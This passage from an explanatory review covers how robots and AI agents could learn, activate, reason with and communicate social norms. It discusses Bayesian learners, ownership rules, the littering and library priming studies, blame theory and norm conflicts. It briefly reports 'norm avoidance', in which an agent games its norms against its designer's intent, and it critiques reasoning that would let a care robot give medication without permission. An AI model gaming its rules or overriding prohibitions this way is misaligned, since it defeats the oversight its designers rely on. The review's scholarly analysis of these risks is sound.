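Each yes raises the lower end, and the upper end stays at 1 until the first no. Recent answers count for more than old ones, so the order matters. If the visitor who said no had come first, the final interval would have been [0.36, 0.872]. This weighting is useful when norms change, but not when the order of visitors is due to chance.

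With these weights, every answer shrinks the interval to 80% of its previous width, whether or not people agree. After 20 answers the interval would be only about 0.01 wide, so the robot would look certain of its estimate, yet the next visitor could still move it by almost 0.2. The algorithm sets the weights afresh at each step, so a designer could avoid this problem by reducing p₂ as evidence accumulates.

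The algorithm is also difficult to scale. It treats each person's full set of answers as one possible arrangement of true and false norms, which allows for links between norms, such as the one between a ban on talking and a ban on yelling. But 14 actions allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, arrangements, and 40 actions would allow more than a trillion.

### From the library into the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on observations from the detection experiment, using two simulated agents that walked from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew where it was, but Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway, so it counted what it observed there towards the norms of both rooms. The table gives some of the results.

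| Permission | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

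Agent 1 kept the two contexts apart. Human data existed for ten of the twelve permissions, and Agent 1's intervals contained the human figure for all ten, while Agent 2's did so for only four. Agent 2 was also more confident, because it had used the doorway observations twice. Its intervals were about 0.22 wide, instead of 0.37, for the actions that people had judged in both rooms. This is a serious problem for a real robot, because its mistakes about context would look like additional evidence. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that agents could discover such errors by comparing their intervals with each other's or with human consensus.

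Every "observation" in the test was a person's answer to a direct question about what is permitted, which is closer to testimony, so neither agent had to infer norms from behaviour. Sarathy and colleagues propose that a robot that sees someone being quiet could infer that the person endorses a norm to be quiet. By the same reasoning, a robot at the beach would infer that everyone eating ice cream endorses a norm to eat it. This inference does little harm with permissions, the only type of norm they tested, because people usually do things that are permitted. For obligations, the algorithm would need a separate way to tell norms from desires.

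### Learning to behave without learning a norm

Most of the learning methods that Malle and colleagues review do not produce norms. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn rewards, which could include people's approval. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it watches others and infers what they value from how they act. Both methods give the agent a measure of how good each action is in each situation.

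Malle and colleagues argue that this is not enough. An action may have the highest value because of a norm, a desire, a habit or physical convenience, and the agent has not stored which. It can therefore report that the action is best, but not which norm requires it. It also cannot detect a conflict between two norms, because it has no separate norms to compare.

Suppose answering a phone in the library earns 5 points because the call matters and loses 4 because it disturbs readers. A robot that has learned only the total, 1, will answer. But it cannot use that total to distinguish this case from an action that is worth 1 and disturbs nobody, so it cannot tell that the library case deserves an apology. This argument is convincing for agents that store only totals. It does not apply to a reward learner that keeps a separate score for each norm, though someone would first have to tell that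 learner what the norms are or give it a way to find them.

Malle and colleagues also have practical objections. An agent that learned by watching a classroom could conclude that the teacher was breaking the norms, because the teacher behaves differently from everyone else. Trial and error in a real hospital or school would mean letting a robot offend or hurt people to learn. A simulated world would be safer, but building one might be as hard as programming the norms directly.

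*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises a similar concern, that learning from rewards does not guarantee what an agent has learned. The thesis therefore pairs a reward learner with a supervisor that reasons about explicit norms. Explicit norms make it possible to check an agent, but the thesis warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms in a way its designer did not intend.

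### Programs that learn explicit norms

A machine can learn explicit norms from behaviour or feedback. Malle and colleagues credit Kasenberg and Scheutz with algorithms that learn such norms from observed behaviour and can recognise conflicts. Malle and colleagues therefore object to what most methods produce, and other researchers have since built learners that produce rules.

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught ownership rules to a Baxter robot. When the robot was about to throw away an object, a user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" From this reprimand, the robot learned that the user owned the object and that it must not throw away that object or the user's things in general. It later refused another person's order to discard something it believed belonged to the first user. The robot could also generalise from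 individual permissions and refusals to a written rule, such as a ban on picking up anything that somebody owns.

In simulations with 20 blocks, the system's rules predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly when it had examples for every block and knew who owned what. With examples for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, they predicted 76.1% correctly, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. The researchers chose the vocabulary in advance, including the idea of ownership, and left conflicts between norms for later work. Even so, the system shows that a robot can turn disapproval into a rule it can apply to a new order.

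Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, studied how agents can learn norms by observation, without sanctions. Their simulated agents collected apples, owned patches of land and depended on a river that needed cleaning. A newcomer watched three experienced agents and considered 68 possible norms. It assumed that the others shared a set of norms and otherwise pursued their own rewards, so it could estimate how likely their behaviour would be if a given norm were in force.

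This gives obeyed prohibitions an observable effect. Suppose the newcomer starts with a 5% belief that there is a rule against taking apples from other agents' land. It then sees a hungry agent walk past a neighbour's apples. If agents would do so 90% of the time under the rule and 30% without it, the sighting triples the odds that the rule exists. After five such sightings, the newcomer's belief would be about 93%. These numbers are invented, but the program uses the same principle. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that no current algorithm could make use of the benefits people forgo. Oldenburg and Tan's learner does so because it has a model of what the other agents want.

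When the experienced agents followed five norms, the newcomer on average accepted 83% of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on rewards had needed millions. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were among the five. Some of the others overlapped with real norms, and some were accidents. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from ever being more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw agents move in that condition and concluded that they must not. It also tended to miss farmers' obligation to pay the cleaner, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

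Prohibitions were not always harder to learn than obligations. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulations, where novices replaced agents that died, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. All six agents obeyed the ban, but only two had each role, so a novice had few chances to see that role's obligations fulfilled. The difficulty that Malle and colleagues described is therefore not universal, and is greatest for a learner that cannot tell what people would otherwise have done. The simulated agents could see everyone and had a good model of their simple world, while a robot in a library would have to guess why a visitor had walked past an unattended laptop.

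Other programs learn norms from what people say. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a system that turns sentences into records with separate fields for the behaviour, its context, its permissibility and its frequency. "You should not eat on the bus" supplies the permissibility, and "People never eat on the bus" supplies the frequency. Olson and Forbus separate the two because a behaviour, such as cheating, can be common but impermissible. They object to the 2019 definition because it requires a community to follow its norms as well as demand them.

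Their system uses a rule to combine testimony, and the order of the evidence does not affect the result. If two independent speakers each give 0.6 support to a ban and nobody contradicts them, the combined support is 1 - 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. The method can also represent evidence that rules out only some options. In one of their examples, a child sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor, and nobody reacts. The child can conclude that this is either obligatory or optional without deciding which.

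### Teaching a robot before it starts work

Malle, Bello and Scheutz concluded in 2019 that the safest approach was a hybrid in which designers supply an initial set of norms and the robot adds to and revises them. In 2020, Malle and colleagues published a method that applies this idea to a hospital robot that assists nurses. Researchers first collect the norms of the robot's future workplace from experiments, training manuals and interviews. The robot then plays a "norm-learning game", initially in text and later in virtual reality, in which people from that community correct its plans.

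In the game, a teacher might tell the robot that it is at the front desk and has to take medication to Ms. Jones's room. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher can correct three kinds of mistake. The robot may have misjudged the context, left out a norm (such as asking the chief physician for permission), or given a norm the wrong strength (for instance, by treating entering the room as more important than announcing itself). The robot can also break prohibitions in the game without hurting anyone, which makes up for how rarely it would see violations in a well-run hospital. Because the game starts without a complete simulated world, it partly addresses the 2019 worry about the cost of building one.

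This method relies mostly on instruction and correction, and much less on observation. That is sensible given the weaknesses of observation, but it makes the robot dependent on its teachers. Teachers may forget to mention prohibitions, which people list less readily than prescriptions, and the 2019 paper warns that some people will deliberately teach a robot badly. The 2020 paper proposes a model that had not yet been fully tested.

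### Norms learned from text

Language models complicate the argument about representations. They can generate statements of norms, as the model in Li and colleagues' experiments did, although their designers do not give them the kind of explicit norm store that Malle and colleagues had in mind. However, a stated norm may be incorrect or may not guide what the model does.

Text also contains much that an observer at the beach would miss. People write down rules, complain about violations and explain why something was rude, so a model can learn of prohibitions that it would never see anyone break. But text teaches a model what people in general have written, while a robot needs to know the norms of a particular place. Li and colleagues' simulated communities had arbitrary local norms, which the model often failed to work out by watching. Wynn and colleagues' models made another form of the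 ice-cream mistake when they copied unenforced quirks. The second half of the 2019 argument, about noticing and handling conflicts, also still has some force, because Abrams and colleagues' models had trouble with conflicting norms.

Oldenburg and Tan suggest using a language model to supply a norm learner's starting beliefs, which the learner would then correct through observation. This could reduce the number of false norms it learns. A model would presumably assign a higher probability to a rule against taking other people's apples than to one against moving beside a dirty river, so the learner would need much more evidence to accept the river rule. They did not test the idea, but the robot would also be slower to learn a real local norm that seemed strange to most of the people who wrote the model's training text.

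## Reasoning with norms and acting on them

A library robot is carrying books when a reader gets up and knocks over his coffee. He is wearing headphones and doesn't notice the coffee running across the table towards an old atlas. Within a few seconds, the robot has to recall the relevant norms, notice that something has gone wrong, judge the reader's part in it and decide what to do, given that shouting a warning would break the rule about being quiet. Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues based their account of these steps largely on human psychology, but the evidence about people is much stronger for some steps than for others.

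### How a situation brings norms to mind

In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues cite two studies to show that cues in a situation activate norms automatically. According to their brief summaries, garbage on the floor triggers the norm against littering and the sight of a library triggers the norm of being quiet, but the original results are more complicated.

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) reported five field experiments in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. They distinguished *descriptive norms*, what most people do, from *injunctive norms*, what most people approve of. These correspond roughly to prevalence and normative demand. The researchers expected each kind of norm to guide behaviour mainly when something drew attention to it.

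In one experiment, researchers either cleaned the floor of a parking garage or scattered litter over it. As 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars, each met a stranger, actually a research assistant, who either dropped a handbill or just walked past. Each visitor then found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. In another experiment, 484 residents of a women's dormitory found a flier in their mailboxes, and the researchers varied what was on the floor.

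| Place | What people saw | Share who littered |
|---|---|---|
| Garage | clean floor, stranger walks past | 14% |
| Garage | clean floor, stranger drops a handbill | 6% |
| Garage | littered floor, stranger walks past | 32% |
| Garage | littered floor, stranger drops a handbill | 54% |
| Dormitory | clean floor | 10.7% |
| Dormitory | one piece of watermelon rind on a clean floor | 3.6% |
| Dormitory | littered floor, including the rind | 26.7% |

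A floor full of garbage therefore made people litter more. Only the single piece of rind had the effect that the 2019 summary describes. Cialdini and his co-authors thought the rind drew attention to how clean everyone else had kept the place. The drop from 14% to 6% in the garage fits this explanation but was too small to be statistically reliable on its own.

Signs of disapproval worked differently. In a later garage experiment, the researchers swept the litter into piles, which suggested that somebody objected to it. After seeing a stranger drop a handbill, 18% of people littered where the litter was in piles and 45% where it was scattered. The last experiment used only messages on handbills. When the handbill asked people not to litter, 10% littered it, compared with 25% when it advertised a month of fine arts. Rates for messages about recycling, switching off lights and voting fell in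 between, and were lower for norms that students had rated as more closely related to the one against littering.

Cialdini and colleagues attribute this last pattern to *spreading activation*, in which thinking of one concept brings related concepts to mind more easily. If they are right, norms can activate one another because they are similar in meaning. The network proposed in 2019 instead links norms that tend to become active in the same context. The evidence for links based on meaning is modest because, although the overall trend was reliable, only the two extreme messages differed reliably from each other.

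Nobody measured what the people in these experiments were thinking, so the rind may have reminded the residents that people disapprove of littering, rather than that few people littered. The finding also did not fully replicate. Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct*, again found less littering in clean places than in littered ones, but their results for a single piece of litter contradicted the original. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication and its outcome as mixed.

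The more general claim about attention has better support, although much of it comes from the same researchers. A later paper with the same main title, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000), reports three experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when something had focused them on it. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* adds that a focus on disapproval reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, even away from the place where the researchers had evoked the norm. An activated norm can thus outlast the context that activated it, which would not happen in a robot that swapped one set of norms for another at each doorway.

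### The library experiments

In *The Silence of the Library* (2003), Aarts and Dijksterhuis asked whether a place can activate a norm without a conscious decision. In their first experiment, 50 students looked at a picture for 30 seconds. Some saw a library and expected to go there afterwards, some saw the same library with no visit planned, and some saw an empty railway platform and expected to go to the station. They then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Students who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 and 578 milliseconds for the other two groups. The three groups did not differ reliably on unrelated words.

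In the second experiment, 69 students saw the same pictures and then read words aloud. Those who expected to visit the library spoke about 1.4 decibels more quietly than the others. In the third experiment, 42 students expected to visit either an exclusive restaurant or the station, and then ate a crumbly biscuit. The restaurant group cleared crumbs from the table 1.8 times on average, and the station group 0.6 times. Within the restaurant group, the students who cleared crumbs most often had been the quickest to connect the restaurant with words such as "well-mannered" a month earlier.

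So seeing a library had no detectable effect unless people planned to go there. Aarts and Dijksterhuis think this makes sense, because someone who passes a library on the way to the cafeteria has no reason to speak softly. For a robot, this would mean that its intentions help determine which norms become active.

These results call for caution because the groups were small and most of the main results only just reached statistical significance. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) extended the library work with two more experiments, but two of its three researchers had also done the earlier work. *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008) also reports that planning a visit makes a place's norms more relevant, but it is weak support because Diederik Stapel admitted in 2011 to inventing data.

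Aarts and Dijksterhuis also drew support from studies of *behavioural priming*, in which a passing reminder of something changes what people do. The most famous reported that students walked more slowly after reading words related to old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the original effects were very large, but each study had only 30 participants, and a prominent 2012 attempt to reproduce the result failed. Dijksterhuis had found a much smaller and statistically unreliable effect in 1998. Scientific American reported failed replications of other priming work by Dijksterhuis, but noted that nobody suspected fraud.

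The result on word recognition is easier to believe than the results on voices and crumbs, since psychologists have shown many times that one idea speeds up the recognition of related words. But ordinary association should have had some effect even when no visit was planned, and the difference in that case was too small to detect. The library study is therefore a plausible hint about how norms come to mind, but not a sound basis for designing a robot.

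### Recognising the context or responding to its features

In 2015 Malle and colleagues proposed two models of how norms become active, and the 2019 paper describes both. In the first, the agent works out what context it is in and then activates all the norms for that context. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that it is in a library or a bookshop, and then sees people studying at desks. If 80% of libraries and 10% of bookshops have such desks, the odds become eight to one, or 89%, in favour of a library. The absence of a till would raise them further. Once the robot is confident enough, it activates the norms about quiet, drinks and borrowing together. (The numbers are invented.)

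In the second model, individual features of a scene activate norms directly, and the agent never identifies where it is. A coffee cup activates a norm about keeping drinks away from books, someone else's phone activates a norm against picking it up, and a person giving a speech activates a norm against interrupting. The agent relies on these features occurring together in combinations that produce a set of norms suited to the place.

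The models would differ if a library held an evening reception in its reading room. A robot that classified the event as a party would drop the rule about quiet. A robot that responded to single features would get one norm from the bookshelves and another from the wine glasses, and have to settle the conflict. But if the first robot mistook the reception for an ordinary evening, all of its norms about noise and drinks would be wrong.

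Malle and colleagues also suggest a combination in which a few salient objects activate a few norms, those norms make one context more likely than others, and this guess directs attention to further features that could confirm it. They point out that contexts often depend on relations that a plain list of objects would miss, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain room.

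The experiments do not show which model is right about people. The rind looks like a single feature that activates a single norm. The picture of the library could have had its effect through the place as a whole or through its shelves. Neither model explains why a planned visit should matter.

### Noticing that something is wrong

According to Malle and Scheutz, people detect norm violations quickly because they have so much practice with their network of norms. The best-known evidence on speed is *Right or Wrong?*, a 2009 study of brain responses by Jos van Berkum and colleagues. People with contrasting political and ethical backgrounds filled in an attitude survey on topics such as drugs and medical ethics, reading each statement one word at a time while electrodes recorded their brain activity. When a word such as "acceptable" in a statement about euthanasia made the statement clash with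 the reader's values, the brain response changed within 200 to 250 milliseconds.

This is strong evidence that people register a clash with their values almost at once, before they could have reasoned about it, but much weaker evidence about norms. In the survey, participants read opinions they disagreed with but did not see anyone break a rule. Someone may also reject euthanasia while knowing that the community permits it, and their response would then reflect a personal value rather than a norm. The participants also did not have to pick a violation out of a busy scene, as the robot must when it sees a cup, a table, a man leaving and a spreading brown stain.

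How an observer describes an event also affects whether it looks like a violation. Suppose an airline pilot with a heart condition ticks "no" on a medical form and keeps flying. Most concretely, he has made a mark on paper, which no norm forbids. More abstractly, he has given a false answer on a medical form, deceived his employer and put his passengers at risk, and each of these descriptions matches a different norm. An agent that knew only the rule "declare heart conditions" would miss a pilot who hid his epilepsy, while one that knew only "do not endanger people" would have to work out how a tick on a form could lead to a crash.

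One practical use for the hierarchy of concrete rules, principles and values that Malle and Scheutz describe is detecting norm violations. They proposed that a robot could start with sentences, such as one about a woman who fakes an injury after a car accident. The words "automobile accident" and "faked an injury" could together activate the norms about insurance, including the one against false claims. The robot would then have found a violation that no single word in the sentence names.

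### From a bad event to a blameworthy person

Malle and Scheutz distinguish two kinds of judgment. An *event judgment* is that something bad or forbidden has happened, for example that coffee is ruining an atlas. An *agent judgment*, such as blame, concerns the person involved and needs more information. *A Theory of Blame* (2014), by Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, sets out the order in which people look for that information:

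1. They notice an event that violates a norm.
2. They ask whether a person caused it. If a gust of wind had tipped the cup, they would not blame the reader.
3. They ask whether the person acted intentionally.
4. If so, they consider the person's reasons, and good reasons reduce the blame.
5. If not, they ask whether the person should have prevented the event and whether he could have.

The reader knocked over his cup by accident, so the last question matters most. He had brought an open cup to a table with an old atlas on it and could easily have left the cup outside. People would probably blame him somewhat, but much less than if he had poured the coffee out on purpose.

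Malle and Scheutz illustrate what this means for robots with the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge this to be intentional. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, this reason confirms their judgment, but if they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, they conclude that it was an accident. A robot would also have to start by presuming that the act was intentional and then revise that presumption in the right direction. Malle and Scheutz suggest a simplified program that searches sentences for words indicating causes, intentions and reasons.

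In *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (2017), Guglielmo and Malle tested the order in which people seek information when judging blame. They told people about a bad event and let them ask for more information. People were most likely, and quickest, to ask about causes first, then intention, and then either reasons or prevention. People kept to this order under time pressure. In *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame* (2019), Monroe and Malle gave people new facts after their first judgment. People lowered their blame in response to mitigating facts about as readily as they raised it in response to aggravating ones.

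A rival view holds that people often blame first and then interpret the facts to fit. In *Culpable Causation* (1992), the psychologist Mark Alicke described a driver who speeds home and has an accident. People rated the driver as more of a cause of the accident when he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them, though his motive had no bearing on what caused the crash. Knobe, who was a consultant on the Navy project, published a similar finding in 2003. Participants read about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. Of those who read that it would harm the environment, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read that it would help said he helped it intentionally.

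Guglielmo and Malle replied in *Can Unintended Side Effects Be Intentional?* (2010) that the result depends on which answers people are offered. When people could choose among several descriptions, they rarely called the harm intentional and tended to say that the chairman had knowingly brought it about. This is a good reply to Knobe's case, but it doesn't explain the case of Alicke's driver.

The experiment on the order of questions cannot settle the question either, because someone could ask about causes first and still give a biased answer. The experiment on updating is a better test and supports Malle's theory for ordinary cases. But Monroe and Malle found that bias could appear when people judged members of another group. The steps therefore seem to describe well what people do when they expect to have to justify their blame, but they are less reliable in other cases.

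A robot can follow the theory's steps to judge people fairly, even if people often fail to follow them. But to predict how people will judge it, which was Bello's original reason for wanting a model of blame, the robot also has to allow for their biases.

### Turning norms into action

In the 2019 paper, the three deontic types affect an agent's plans differently. A prescription creates a goal, and the strength of the demand sets the goal's priority. A permission lets the agent keep a current goal. A prohibition stops the agent from pursuing a goal if the plan involves a forbidden action or result. In the library, the duty to protect the books would give the robot the goal of saving the atlas. The permission to move about the aisles would let it keep its goal of making the delivery, and the ban on loud voices would count against shouting.

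Malle and colleagues cite research on software agents for this scheme, not an experiment with people. They also saw that a robot would soon have too much to compute if it compared every possible step with every prohibition it knew. They proposed that it plan mainly from the prescriptions for its context, which are fewer. If someone gave the robot a goal that matched none of these prescriptions, it could ask about the goal first ("This goal is not among my duties…").

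This would reduce the work, but the robot could still pursue a proper goal by improper means. For example, it could save the atlas by mopping up the coffee with the reader's scarf. It would also need a check on its actions. Scheutz and Malle had built a simple one into their robot architecture in 2014. When the robot reached an action on its list of forbidden actions, it searched for a permissible alternative or a new plan. If it found neither, it could use a separate reasoning component to determine whether refusing to act would be morally worse. It could override the prohibition only if refusing was worse. Otherwise, it gave up the task.

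They also wanted designers to be able to forbid outcomes, since nobody can list every action that might damage a book. This is harder for the robot, which must then work out whether a planned result implies a forbidden one. That reasoning may never finish unless the designer limits it.

### When norms conflict

The robot can probably avoid the conflict over the atlas by putting down its books and lifting the atlas out of the way. But sometimes every option breaks a norm. Scheutz and Malle define a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. In deontic logic, this is OA, OB and ¬◇(A ∧ B), where O means "obligatory" and ◇ means "physically possible".

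Scheutz and Malle's care robot faces a norm conflict when it cannot reach its supervisor, because it must keep the patient's pain as low as possible but must not give any medication without permission. They consider resolving the conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Since the robot cannot obtain permission, it has no duty to obtain it, and they suggest that it may then also drop the ban on acting without permission. This last step is doubtful, because being unable to ask for permission does not normally entitle someone to act without it. The same reasoning would allow the robot to give a dangerous drug whenever the network failed.

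The 2019 paper relies on strength of demand instead. If every option breaks some norm, the agent should choose the one with the lowest penalty, and breaking a stronger norm carries a higher penalty. In an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that the paper describes, the penalty also grows with the time the violation lasts. Suppose the robot cannot reach the atlas in time and the penalty is simply strength multiplied by seconds. The robot should shout, because a two-second shout against a rule of strength 0.8 would carry a penalty of 1.6, while letting the atlas soak for a minute, against a duty of strength 0.9, would carry a penalty of 54.

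The same sum gives absurd results elsewhere. Leaving a chair out of place for eight hours, against a rule of strength 0.1, would score 2,880, far more than hitting somebody for one second, against a rule of full strength. A designer would have to choose weights that prevent this. The demand scale offers little help, because Malle's ratings rank the words without showing how far apart they are.

It is also unclear whether people settle conflicts this way. Both works that Malle and colleagues cite for the idea are about artificial agents. The trolley cases suggest that strength of demand is not enough, since the norm against killing is equally strong whether a person diverts the trolley or pushes a man off the bridge, yet most people judge the two acts differently. In 2014, Scheutz and Malle had already asked for robots that could distinguish means, ends and side effects, a distinction that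 a single number for each norm does not capture. Malle and Scheutz also wrote in 2015 that each context slightly changes which norms matter most, so a robot could not rely on one fixed ranking.

### Empathy, self-regulation and self-interest

People also rely on empathy and self-regulation to comply with norms. Empathy makes other people's interests matter to them, and self-regulation helps them resist the temptation to put their own interests first. Malle and Scheutz left both out of the robot version in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014). A designer could reasonably argue that a robot without selfish desires needs neither.

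The argument is weakest as an account of people. In the garage and the dormitory, between 3.6% and 54% of people littered, although nearly everyone knows the norm against it. A model that contained only norms and their strengths would not predict any littering, because no norm requires it. The model would also have to include the nuisance of holding on to a handbill and the attention that makes people remember the norm. Norms and their strengths would also not be enough to explain people who notice violations by others but do not comply themselves.

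The social theorist Jon Elster partly defends leaving self-interest out. In *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989), he argues that norms motivate people in their own way and are not just disguised self-interest. He imagines a man who would pay a neighbour's son ten dollars to mow his lawn but would rather do it himself than pay eleven. Offered twenty dollars to mow another neighbour's identical lawn, the man would probably refuse. He would accept if he cared only about time and money, but he refuses because of a norm against doing such work for neighbours.

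If Elster is right, a robot can follow a norm directly, without needing a selfish motive. This fits the 2019 requirement that an agent comply because others follow and demand the norm. But two other parts of his view make it harder to reproduce human compliance in a planner. First, he thinks much of the influence of norms comes from emotions such as shame, guilt and embarrassment, which the robot version lacks. Second, he holds that following a norm, unlike making a rational choice, does not depend on outcomes. A robot that minimises the total severity of its violations does choose by outcomes. It would jump a queue today to avoid two equally serious violations tomorrow, whereas a person following the norm as Elster describes would wait.

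Empathy is harder to dismiss than self-interest. Scheutz and Malle wrote that a human carer's choice about the medication would probably depend on how severe the pain was, the carer's empathy for the patient and their willingness to ignore strict orders. They concluded that a robot modelled on human behaviour would need a capacity for empathy. A year later, Malle and Scheutz answered the writer LaChat's claim that a moral robot must be able to feel others' pain by arguing that people who feel another's pain can still act badly. They added that few would object to a robot that reduced pain by some other means, such as careful attention to people's emotional states.

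This is convincing about the feeling itself, but empathy also supplies information. In the formula for the care robot, pain is either present or absent, so a mild ache creates the same duty as agony. A carer with empathy would treat them very differently. A robot without empathy would need some other way to estimate how bad the pain is and how much that should count against the supervisor's rule.

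The component that inspects each action, blocks forbidden ones and looks for alternatives is a partial counterpart to human self-regulation. The robot has no desires of its own, but it needs this component because its task can conflict with a norm, just as a person's desire can. A robot with a delivery to finish has a reason to drive past the spreading coffee, and that reason may be strong if its designers reward it only for prompt deliveries.

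## Talking about norms: moral vocabulary, criticism and justification

Suppose the robot saved the atlas from the spilled coffee by sweeping the reader's notes off the table. When he takes off his headphones, he will want to know why his notes are on the floor. Someone should also tell him that he shouldn't keep open cups next to old books. Malle and Scheutz treat conversations like this as a separate part of moral competence. A robot that correctly judged the reader to be careless but said nothing would do little to prevent another spill.

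### Why private judgment is not enough

Malle and Scheutz (2015) argue that the most important social function of morality is to let people regulate one another's behaviour, and that this requires communication as well as good judgment. Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014) similarly complain in *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism* that psychologists had concentrated on judgment, reasoning and emotion, which all take place inside the observer, and had neglected how one person's criticism changes another's conduct.

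Communities also regulate blame. Voiklis and Malle argue in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* (2017) that this pushes people to make fair moral judgments based on evidence. Someone who publicly accuses a reader of ruining a book must be ready to show that he did it, while someone who only thinks so can be wrong without consequence. A robot that voiced its criticism could similarly learn from people's objections.

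This is a good argument that communities need communication, though not all of it has to be verbal. People also regulate one another with glares, and in Cialdini and colleagues' garage study, sweeping litter into piles was enough to reduce littering. Voiklis and colleagues left gestures and facial expressions to later research because they considered language the dominant medium. In 2014, they predicted that speech would be most important for any near-term artificial moral agent. A robotic car, for example, would have to discuss other drivers' violations with its passengers. A rescue robot would have to explain to its supervisor why it had saved one person before another, so that the supervisor could adjust the robot's values if necessary.

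Robots may not be free to criticise people as people do one another. Malle and Scheutz expect people to regard robots as low in status, and low-status individuals cannot always voice moral criticism. A robot would therefore need to know the norms of blaming, and sometimes hold back unless something more important, such as safety, was at stake. In the library, it might ignore a professor's muttering but speak up about a blocked fire exit.

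### Words for norms, violations and responses

Once Malle's group had collected moral words from thesauruses and other texts, they tried to recover the hierarchical structure of this vocabulary, as he told Stacey in 2014, so that a computer could represent it efficiently. Malle and Scheutz published a sketch of the result the following year, with three main categories:

- *The normative frame:* words for norms and for people's qualities. In the library, "rule" and "considerate" would belong here.
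- *The norm violation:* words for the violation and for the violator, such as "damage" and "vandal".
- *Responses to violations:* words for what other people do ("scold") and for what the violator does ("apologise").

The vocabulary was meant to help a program categorise and connect moral words in large amounts of text, as a first step towards judging and communicating.

### A map of criticism

Voiklis and colleagues studied verbs of criticism in more detail. They started with forty verbs from Roget's Thesaurus: synonyms of "blame" and the synonyms of those synonyms. After consulting two other dictionaries and a collection of more than 425 million words of American English, they dropped verbs that were rare or had too many unrelated meanings. This left 28, ranging in frequency from "blame" to "chew out".

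The researchers put each verb into the sentence "He [verbed] her for the bad thing she had done" and recruited 300 fluent English speakers to interpret it. Ten groups of 30 each answered one question about all the verbs on a seven-point scale. One group rated how intense the man's emotion was, for example, and another how bad the woman's offence had been. Others rated whether he had acted publicly or only in thought, how socially acceptable his act was, and how likely the two were to talk about it afterwards. Because each participant answered only one question, a participant's belief that severe offences provoke strong emotions, for example, could not create a correlation between the two ratings.

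People mostly agreed within each group. An individual's ratings correlated with the group's at 0.79 on average for acceptability and 0.63 for emotion. Voiklis and colleagues then looked for a small number of dimensions that would account for most of the differences between the verbs. The main one was intensity. Intense criticism implied strong emotion and a severe offence, but people found it less acceptable and less likely to lead to a conversation. The second dimension was interpersonal engagement, which separates confronting the offender from criticising her in her absence or only in thought. Several verbs fell into four clear clusters:

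| | To the offender's face | In the offender's absence |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | lash out, attack, berate | vilify, revile, slander |
| Mild | point the finger, accuse, criticise, blame | disapprove, find fault, object to |

The remaining verbs lay near the middle, and the ten questions could not separate them clearly.

Agreement was weakest in the group that rated how likely the woman was to improve her behaviour, which is what criticism should achieve on Malle's account. An individual's ratings correlated with the group's at only 0.21, and the ratings were largely unrelated to the two main dimensions. Voiklis and colleagues suggest that people could not judge this without knowing more about the offender or the offence. This is plausible, but it means that the map of how people distinguish kinds of criticism doesn't show which kinds change behaviour.

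The map also covers only English, and speakers of other languages may divide criticism differently. In every sentence a man criticises a woman, and participants knew nothing about the pair's status or relationship, which Voiklis and colleagues left for a later study. The ten questions came largely from a theory of blame, and the analysis could find only dimensions that those questions covered. The verbs also describe criticism rather than perform it, so a robot that can rank "berate" as harsher than "criticise" still has to compose a sentence that listeners will hear as mild.

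One experiment with robots supports the idea that the intensity of a reply should match the offence. Jackson and Williams describe it in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*. The experiment paired a more and a less objectionable request with a more and a less polite refusal. When the robot refused the milder request less politely, people liked it less and found it too harsh. When it refused the worse request politely, they thought it was not harsh enough. A robot designed always to be polite would therefore sometimes respond inappropriately.

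### Justifying an act and excusing an accident

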